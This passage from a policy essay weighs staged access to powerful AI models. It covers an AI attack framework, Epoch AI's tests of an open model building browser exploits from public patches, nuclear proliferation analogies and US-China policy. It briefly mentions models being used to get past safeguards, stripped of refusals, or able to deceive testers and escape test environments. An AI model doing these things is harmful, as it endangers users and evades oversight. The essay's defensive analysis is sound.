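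By late November, Microsoft had seen Chinese and North Korean state groups, as well as financially motivated criminals, using ARTEX. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that ARTEX also lets criminals with few resources carry out complex attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026).

ARTEX's author withdrew the program in October, but others had already copied it. It uses familiar methods, such as guessing weak passwords and searching for keys that people have left in public code. Defenders would have gained little against these methods from access to Mythos Preview and a good deal from ordinary precautions. ARTEX is also conspicuous. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that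 such tools "trade stealth for speed", though the Centre warned that later ones may be stealthier.

### How much of this came from open models?

Nobody has publicly shown that an open-weight model caused any of the major incidents of October. ARTEX works with almost any model, open or closed, including versions without safeguards, so no single provider can see all its activity, as Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) explains. The security company CrowdStrike connected an attack on South Korean financial institutions to ARTEX running with Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, according to Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á*. Amazon found attackers stealing keys to AI services and using them to search for more, as Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* relays. Stolen access to frontier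 models reduces criminals' need for open ones.

The evidence on PHP also points away from open models. Investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the computers used to launch the firewall attacks, but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack itself. When Hacktron tested whether models could adapt a PHP attack to a new target, frontier models succeeded within hours, but the open models failed.

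*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports Epoch AI's experiments on the *patch gap*, the time between the publication of a repair in a program's source code and its arrival on users' computers. During that time, anyone can study the repair to learn about the flaw. Epoch gave GLM-5.3, an open model, only information that had been public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to find a way in. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each, and no provider's safeguards stopped it. A visitor to a malicious page would have exposed files without clicking on anything.

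Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including building the test environment. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after Epoch reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost roughly the same in total and failed. Epoch attacked its own test machines, so the experiments do not show that criminals were doing the same.

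The patch gap makes the timing of repairs more important. While few people have a capable model, a software maker can publish a repair and let it spread over several weeks at modest risk. Once anyone can download such a model, attackers can use each published repair as a clue, so a backlog of late repairs gives them many clues. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 once needed only 12 hours to turn a published repair into an attack.

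### Would an open release in April have been bearable?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued early in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He expected that there would have been more security incidents, but that the release would have accelerated existing trouble rather than created a new level of danger. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the capability people feared, and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release.

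Lambert returned to the question on 30 October, after the month's emergencies, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it, and he is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for a change that will be expensive and turbulent. He points out that an attacker who has found a flaw must still complete several steps before anyone is harmed. He also takes reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system is responding.

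Others had predicted much worse. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global risks, said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos, because attackers would be able to exploit unknown flaws in nearly all software. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic credit Glasswing with giving defenders a head start before comparable models reached attackers.

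The calm autumn is evidence against the most alarming predictions, at least for the first two months after the release of a model as capable as GLM-5.3. It is weaker evidence about what would have followed an open release in April, when attackers would have had the same tool as soon as defenders did. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, large companies had spent months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws and had begun to repair them. But few repairs to open-source software were ready by the end of August, so the head start cannot explain much of the calm there. Lambert's conclusion seems more plausible for old-fashioned attacks on badly run networks, which need no advanced model, than for attacks on browsers and operating systems.

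### What months can achieve in biology

Biological defences can't be installed overnight like a software patch. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt proposed a programme of defence because he expects many more people to become able to release new pandemics. To delay them, he wants an international ban on experiments that identify viruses capable of causing a pandemic, liability for those who contribute to a catastrophe, and checks on all orders for synthetic DNA. To detect an outbreak early, laboratories would read all the genetic material in samples such as wastewater and look for anything growing rapidly, without needing to know which pathogen to expect. To defend people, he favours reliable protective equipment for essential workers and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in occupied rooms.

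A delay of several months would help some of these measures much more than others. DNA companies that don't yet screen orders could start fairly soon, since many others already do and the software exists. Laws covering every supplier would take longer, and a single careless supplier could undo much of the benefit. A government could buy and store masks within months if factories had the capacity. It could also begin testing wastewater at a few airports, but a national system that warns of an outbreak quickly enough to matter would probably take years.

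Vaccines are the hardest to develop within a short delay. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast. Before an attack, nobody knows which pathogen to prepare for, so Toner suggests investing in vaccines or drugs that work against whole families of viruses and in factories that can expand production rapidly. Both investments are worth starting during a delay, even though they are unlikely to be finished before it ends.

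There may be more time than the lag between models suggests, because people foresaw this danger. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote in its safety document for Deep Research, a research tool, that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun. There is little sign that governments have used it on the scale she had in mind. According to the Center for AI Safety, by late October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force had held its first meeting and agreed to commission a report on risks, including biological ones. OpenAI's programme for biodefence developers has produced some practical work, but it doesn't replace stockpiles or screening laws.

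### Resilience, and the time it takes

Some critics think that restricting models distracts from such work. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that society should put most of its effort into *resilience*, its capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They say nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single barrier. If one technical advance makes dangerous models cheap, the barrier fails all at once, and any neglect of other defences makes the damage worse. Resilience relies on many separate defences. Screening DNA orders, for instance, protects people whether or not an attacker used AI.

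Kapoor and Narayanan also object to the measures governments would need to keep a restriction working. A delay of a few months needs only modest measures, but lasting denial would require controls on open-weight models, on access to hosted models and perhaps on the movement of researchers. Such controls are precautionary, fall on companies that have not caused the harm, and often bypass ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they want for it. They point to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which would have held back online banking and commerce and which the government eventually abandoned.

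Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of successful adaptation is the automated tools that have long found security flaws at a scale no human could match. The tools were freely available, and defenders came to use them routinely. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because GLM-5.3 can do much of the work of both finding flaws and turning them into attacks. Older tools mostly found flaws, and a skilled person still had to do the rest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that earlier transitions were painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

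Supporters of staged access can reply that resilience takes time to build. Training staff, replacing old equipment and hiring maintainers all take longer than downloading a model. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, saying that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues likewise present adaptation as a complement to restrictions. The main disagreement is over what to do if the delay ends before defenders are ready. Kapoor and Narayanan would resist extending the controls, while Hendrycks and colleagues would keep them indefinitely.

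The delay under Glasswing had some value, because large companies used it to find thousands of flaws, which they are now repairing. But restricting the model did not give open-source projects the people they needed to make repairs, and another five months at the same pace would probably have changed little. Toner admits that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, to prevent great damage, especially if several new dangers arrive together.

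Kapoor and Narayanan think governments favour restrictions partly because they are easier to arrange than resilience. An official can issue an order to a few AI companies, but resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, hospitals and local authorities. They acknowledge that the US government has not been good at this. Restricting a model may even make the problem worse if it lets officials feel they have dealt with the danger. One remedy would be to announce with each restriction which repairs it is meant to allow time for, who will pay for them and how far they must get before access widens.

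## What is left of the delay once states have the capability?

A developer can promise to restrict a model until defenders have finished certain repairs, but the restriction will no longer protect them if a foreign company publishes an equally capable model first. A foreign government may also build or steal such a model without telling anyone. Whether terrorist groups then get the capability depends on what that government does with it. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, none has given one to terrorists.

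### The Khan network

Nuclear technology has nevertheless spread from state to state. Abdul Qadeer Khan built up Pakistan's centrifuge programme with information he had stolen or otherwise acquired in Europe in the 1970s, and with parts he bought through a network of foreign businessmen. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes how he gradually turned this network from buying to selling. By the late 1990s, the network offered the means to enrich uranium and designs for a bomb.

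Iran became Khan's first major customer in about 1987. It received centrifuge designs and samples, and later whole machines that Pakistan no longer wanted. These let it skip many difficult research steps. In October 1990 an intermediary offered Khan's help to Iraq. Iraqi officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample, but the Gulf War began three months later, and they apparently never got one. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023).

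Libya placed by far the largest order, for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges that could have made enough uranium for more than ten bombs a year. It also received documents describing a bomb, apparently a Chinese warhead tested in 1966. China had reportedly helped Pakistan's weapons programme in the early 1980s, so the design seems to have passed from China to Pakistan to Libya.

In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship diverted to Italy, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later, and Pakistan arrested Khan in February 2004.

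Experts still disagree about how much Khan's sales helped his customers. RUSI notes that Libya barely unpacked much of its equipment, partly because it lacked the capacity to use it, and that Iran and North Korea also bought a great deal illicitly on their own. A terrorist group would probably have made even less use of the same equipment than Libya did.

Khan travelled to Afghanistan between 1997 and 2003, and investigators suspected that he or his associates had offered help to al-Qaeda. Time's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran?* reports a warning by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that copies of the design Libya bought could have reached other states or even terrorists. Such a leak would be serious, but a group with the design would still have needed fissile material.

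### Why a state would not hand over a bomb

In *The Sham of All Fears*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2013) argue that states don't give nuclear bombs to terrorists because they would not get away with it. A leader who did not care about retaliation could attack directly. Giving terrorists a bomb therefore only makes sense for a leader who fears retaliation but expects to stay anonymous, and they think that expectation would be wrong.

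They first looked at how often investigators identify the group behind an ordinary terrorist attack. Investigators identified the group in 73 per cent of attacks that killed at least 100 people, compared with 40 per cent of attacks that killed four or fewer. They did so in 36 of the 37 attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or the territory of a major ally.

Investigators would next have to trace the group to its sponsor. A government would entrust a bomb only to a group it had worked with for years, and most such groups have one or two known sponsors. Of the countries that Lieber and Press counted as sponsors of terrorism, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, adds that investigators rely mostly on intercepted calls, informants and tips from allies, so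 gaps in the scientific analysis of bomb debris matter less than officials suggest.

The 36 cases show how often investigators found the attackers, but not how often anyone could have proved that a government had supplied them, and no nuclear case exists to test that step. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) considers the prospects for deterring states in this way uncertain. Still, a leader who supplied nuclear terrorists would be staking the country's survival on keeping it off a very short list of suspects. That risk is a convincing explanation of why no government has knowingly done so.

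It is weaker where no leader makes the decision. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) accepts that a state is very unlikely to give terrorists a nuclear weapon deliberately, but argues that terrorists are more likely to steal fissile material and build a bomb themselves. The world then had roughly 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the Center was particularly worried about security in Russia and Pakistan.

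Officials may also act on their own. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, points out that Lieber and Press assume the supplier is a state and not an individual such as Khan. Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, and by the late 1990s they had signs that he was supplying Iran and North Korea. Pakistan denied it, and Washington had other priorities in its dealings with Pakistan. When his network became public, Khan said he had acted alone and received a conditional pardon. The response to a nuclear attack would surely be much harsher, but his case shows that identifying a seller does not always lead to punishment.

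A reader raised a similar problem in the comments below the article, asking Press whether a government could sponsor an attack and then blame a rogue part of its security forces. Press replied that no sane leader would stake everything on the mercy of his enemies. That reasoning applies to leaders, but it would not deter an official who acts without the leader's knowledge. Press also conceded that a bomb could fall into a rogue commander's hands if a government collapsed, a danger the study did not assess. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* reports that some observers fear something similar in Pakistan, although American and Pakistani officials express confidence in the controls.

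One possible response is to punish carelessness as well as intent. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* describes this as highly contentious. A government that expects punishment for a theft has more reason to guard its material, but also more reason to hide a theft from the countries that could help find what is missing.

### Publication needs no sponsor

If a government keeps a dangerous AI model inside its intelligence service, much of the nuclear reasoning still applies. The model is worth more while few others have it, and terrorists might use a copy against the government that gave it to them. But AI companies also publish model weights, which gives terrorists a model's capabilities at the same time as everyone else. This doesn't require any leader to decide to arm them, and the company may want only customers and a good reputation.

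The threat of retaliation does little to prevent this. Investigators can sometimes tell which model an attacker used. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that CrowdStrike's researchers found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. But identifying the model doesn't show who sponsored the attack, because anyone can download it. The developer may have had no contact with the attackers, and it has no record of what they did with a private copy.

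| What the second state does | How a terrorist group could get the capability | What a restriction elsewhere still achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Its government keeps the model secret | Theft, a leak or a deliberate gift | It still keeps the capability from most terrorist groups |
| Its companies host the model with safeguards | By getting past the weaker country's checks | It helps only if both countries' checks are good |
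| Its companies publish the weights | By downloading them | Very little, for that capability |

The nuclear record is therefore a reasonable guide to the first row of the table but a poor guide to the last. Khan's customers had to find him, pay him and wait for a ship, which intelligence agencies could seize. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the danger from open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

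### How close China is

Epoch AI finds that American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. For example, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored about 145 on Epoch's index when it came out in December 2025, and OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April of the same year.

CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber skills, which is much the same gap because the best open models are Chinese. But on CAISI's private programming test, the restricted Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent, nearly twice GLM-5.2's score.

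All these figures come from models that outsiders could test. A Chinese company or government agency may have a better model that it has not released, as American companies do, so the Chinese state could be closer to the frontier than the averages indicate. For terrorists, the date that matters is when somebody publishes a model. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, terrorist groups would have to wait longer, but the Chinese state would lose no capability.

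### Distillation, theft and resentment

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, may shorten the gap. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the NSA, formally accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, while China called the accusation groundless. It is hard to say how many months distillation saves, since these companies also have capable researchers. Staged access should slow distillation by keeping a model's outputs from rivals.

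Stealing the weights would give a rival the whole model at once. But a government that stole them would have good reason to keep them secret, because publishing them would reveal the theft and give its enemies the capability. The Soviet Union used what Fuchs gave it and did not publish it. By contrast, a company that has distilled a model can present the result as its own and release it to attract customers. Theft may therefore help rival states more, and distillation may help terrorists more, unless the thief is a criminal who wants to sell the weights or an employee who believes they should be freely available.

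Restriction also gives other countries a reason to catch up. In June 2026, the month the US directive barred foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models, Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese company 360 Security Technology, said that such a powerful weapon "can't remain solely in American hands". Mint, which relays the remark from the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that his company had just released a tool it claimed could find flaws about as well as Mythos. Zhou had a product to sell, and China would have tried to catch up anyway. But Stalin drew the same conclusion from the American nuclear monopoly, and a Chinese software maker that can't use Mythos to fix its products has a practical reason to agree with Zhou.

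### Z.ai's two weeks

Chinese developers have begun to hold some things back. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August, and used the time to carry out security reviews and warn organisations about flaws in their systems. This was staged access on a small scale, and no American law required it.

Two weeks is enough time to send warnings but rarely enough to act on them. The faster of the two teams in the earlier example, which repairs half of its flaws every two months, would repair about 15 per cent of them in two weeks. The hold is stronger evidence that Z.ai was willing to wait than that the wait protected anyone.

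Other companies went further that autumn. Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough for people to do real harm with them.

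Removing material about attacks from a model's training data has an advantage over teaching the model to refuse, because someone who strips out the refusals does not automatically get the missing skill. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, called this approach a good balance of cost and effectiveness but said no method could eliminate the risk. Attackers might also teach the model the skill through further training.

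It is not clear how much of this restraint comes from concern about safety. Keeping weights private also makes it easier to charge for a model, and Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot acted after the government proposed new export rules. Z.ai's hold came about two months before that proposal, so it is the best evidence that a Chinese company had its own reason to wait.

### Beijing's unfinished policy

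In July 2026 Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, though some observers took his remark on open source as a promise to keep publishing whatever the risks. Chinese law gives development and security equal weight, and Webster thinks Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them.

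On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. It cited the danger that non-state actors would use them against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack such targets. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would also need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

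- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, safety or use.

Available estimates suggest that by 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold and only four had reached the second, none of them from Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the open model that came closest to Mythos Preview in turning flaws into attacks, would therefore have needed a licence only because of its ranking, unless officials classed it as an attack tool. Size and training effort are easier to measure than danger, but thresholds based on them would have missed GLM-5.3, the most relevant case so far.

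The draft also restricts open models less than it first appears to. It does not cover technology that is already public, and the ministry promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet. An interim system already requires companies to register covered exports, and *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting open models continue to flow while making clear that it can stop them.

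The rules are not only meant to keep weapons from terrorists, and ChinaTalk finds that several mainly protect Chinese companies' intellectual property. The rules may also speed up releases in the short term, because a company that expects to need a licence has an incentive to publish its next large model before they take effect. They were still a proposal when Ding and Anderson wrote on 17 November, two days after the ministry's comment period ended.

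China's safety guidance lists several dangers from advanced models, including deceiving testers and escaping from test environments, but it is not binding. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that the binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China, and were not written mainly to decide whether someone abroad may download a model.

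### What the two governments have discussed

The United States and China have talked about AI several times without settling much. Their first official dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no substantive result. That November, their presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials saw the talks partly as a way to learn about China's advances and weaknesses.

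On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. CBS News reported that Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel when they met in Washington that week (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

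At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he added that its bad elements needed careful management (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Xi called for cooperation on safety. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

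None of these commitments restricts what a company may publish. An incident channel could help if a terrorist group disguised its attack as the other government's, but only after the attack.

Unofficial talks have dealt with terrorists more directly. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought together American and Chinese specialists on AI and national security. In the essays from these meetings, Chan proposes common safety guidelines for models, shared information about people who try to misuse them, and an emergency hotline. Common guidelines would prevent what he calls "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards.

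Two Chinese contributors broadly agree. Zheng Lefeng argues that limiting terrorists' access is easier to negotiate than limits on the two countries' own AI, since neither country has to weaken its position against the other. Qi Haotian favours small, practical steps, such as similar safeguards for chemistry and biology, and wants any restrictions to allow for economic development. These essays show that specialists in both countries can describe a shared interest, but they do not commit either government, and Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggests that a treaty is not close.

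### Restricting alone

If American companies restrict a capability for a year and a Chinese company publishes it after five months, almost anyone looking for it can get it during the last seven months. Defenders outside the programme still can't use the American model and may have to use the foreign one instead, as Hugging Face did in July. A restriction therefore needs a review as soon as someone publishes a comparable model. Anthropic and OpenAI may still have good reasons to restrict capabilities of their newest models that the published model lacks.

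Acting alone is still useful because it provides the first five months of delay, and a developer that stays ahead can get a similar delay for each new capability. But the length of the delay depends on decisions in other countries, so a government cannot guarantee hospitals a year to prepare.

### What an agreement would need to cover

An agreement to keep dangerous models from terrorists could leave each country free to build the most capable models it can. It would mainly have to govern publication, and would have to define dangerous models by what they can do, since GLM-5.3 shows how much a limit on size or training can miss. Both countries would have to accept the same tests. That is feasible for cyber skills, where American, British and Chinese testers already use some of the same tests, but much harder in biology, where nobody has a good measure of how close a model is to being dangerous.

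Agreeing on the length of the delay would also be difficult. A permanent ban would become harder to maintain as costs fell, while a two-week hold would achieve little. An agreed minimum of several months, with early warnings to software makers in both countries, would at least give everyone a date to plan for. The countries would need similar safeguards and customer checks for hosted models, and would have to protect their weights from thieves who might publish them. Sharing information about suspicious users could help, although the two governments might struggle to agree on who counts as a terrorist, and each would worry about revealing how it had identified those users.

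Checking compliance would be easier than in most arms control, because a company cannot publish a model for the whole world in secret, while inspectors struggle to find a hidden weapons programme. But discovery would come too late. An inspector who catches a country enriching uranium may have months before it has a bomb, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The agreement would therefore have to require notice and testing before release, and each government would have to make its own companies comply.

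The Chinese and American governments both have reasons to resist limits on open models. Chinese companies won users and trust abroad by publishing their models' weights, and Xi has promised developing countries open AI as an alternative to expensive Western systems. The Trump administration wants the world to adopt American open models. Poorer countries would also have little reason to join an agreement that only took free models away from them, so it would probably have to offer them hosted access or help with their defences.

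Other countries' cooperation would matter, because an agreement between only the United States and China would not be enough for long. France's Mistral AI also publishes models, and as costs fall, developers in more countries will be able to reach any given level of capability. Zheng wants the United States and China to reach an understanding first and then extend it through the United Nations. That order makes sense while the two countries have nearly all the best models, but a single company elsewhere could still end the arrangement by publishing its model.
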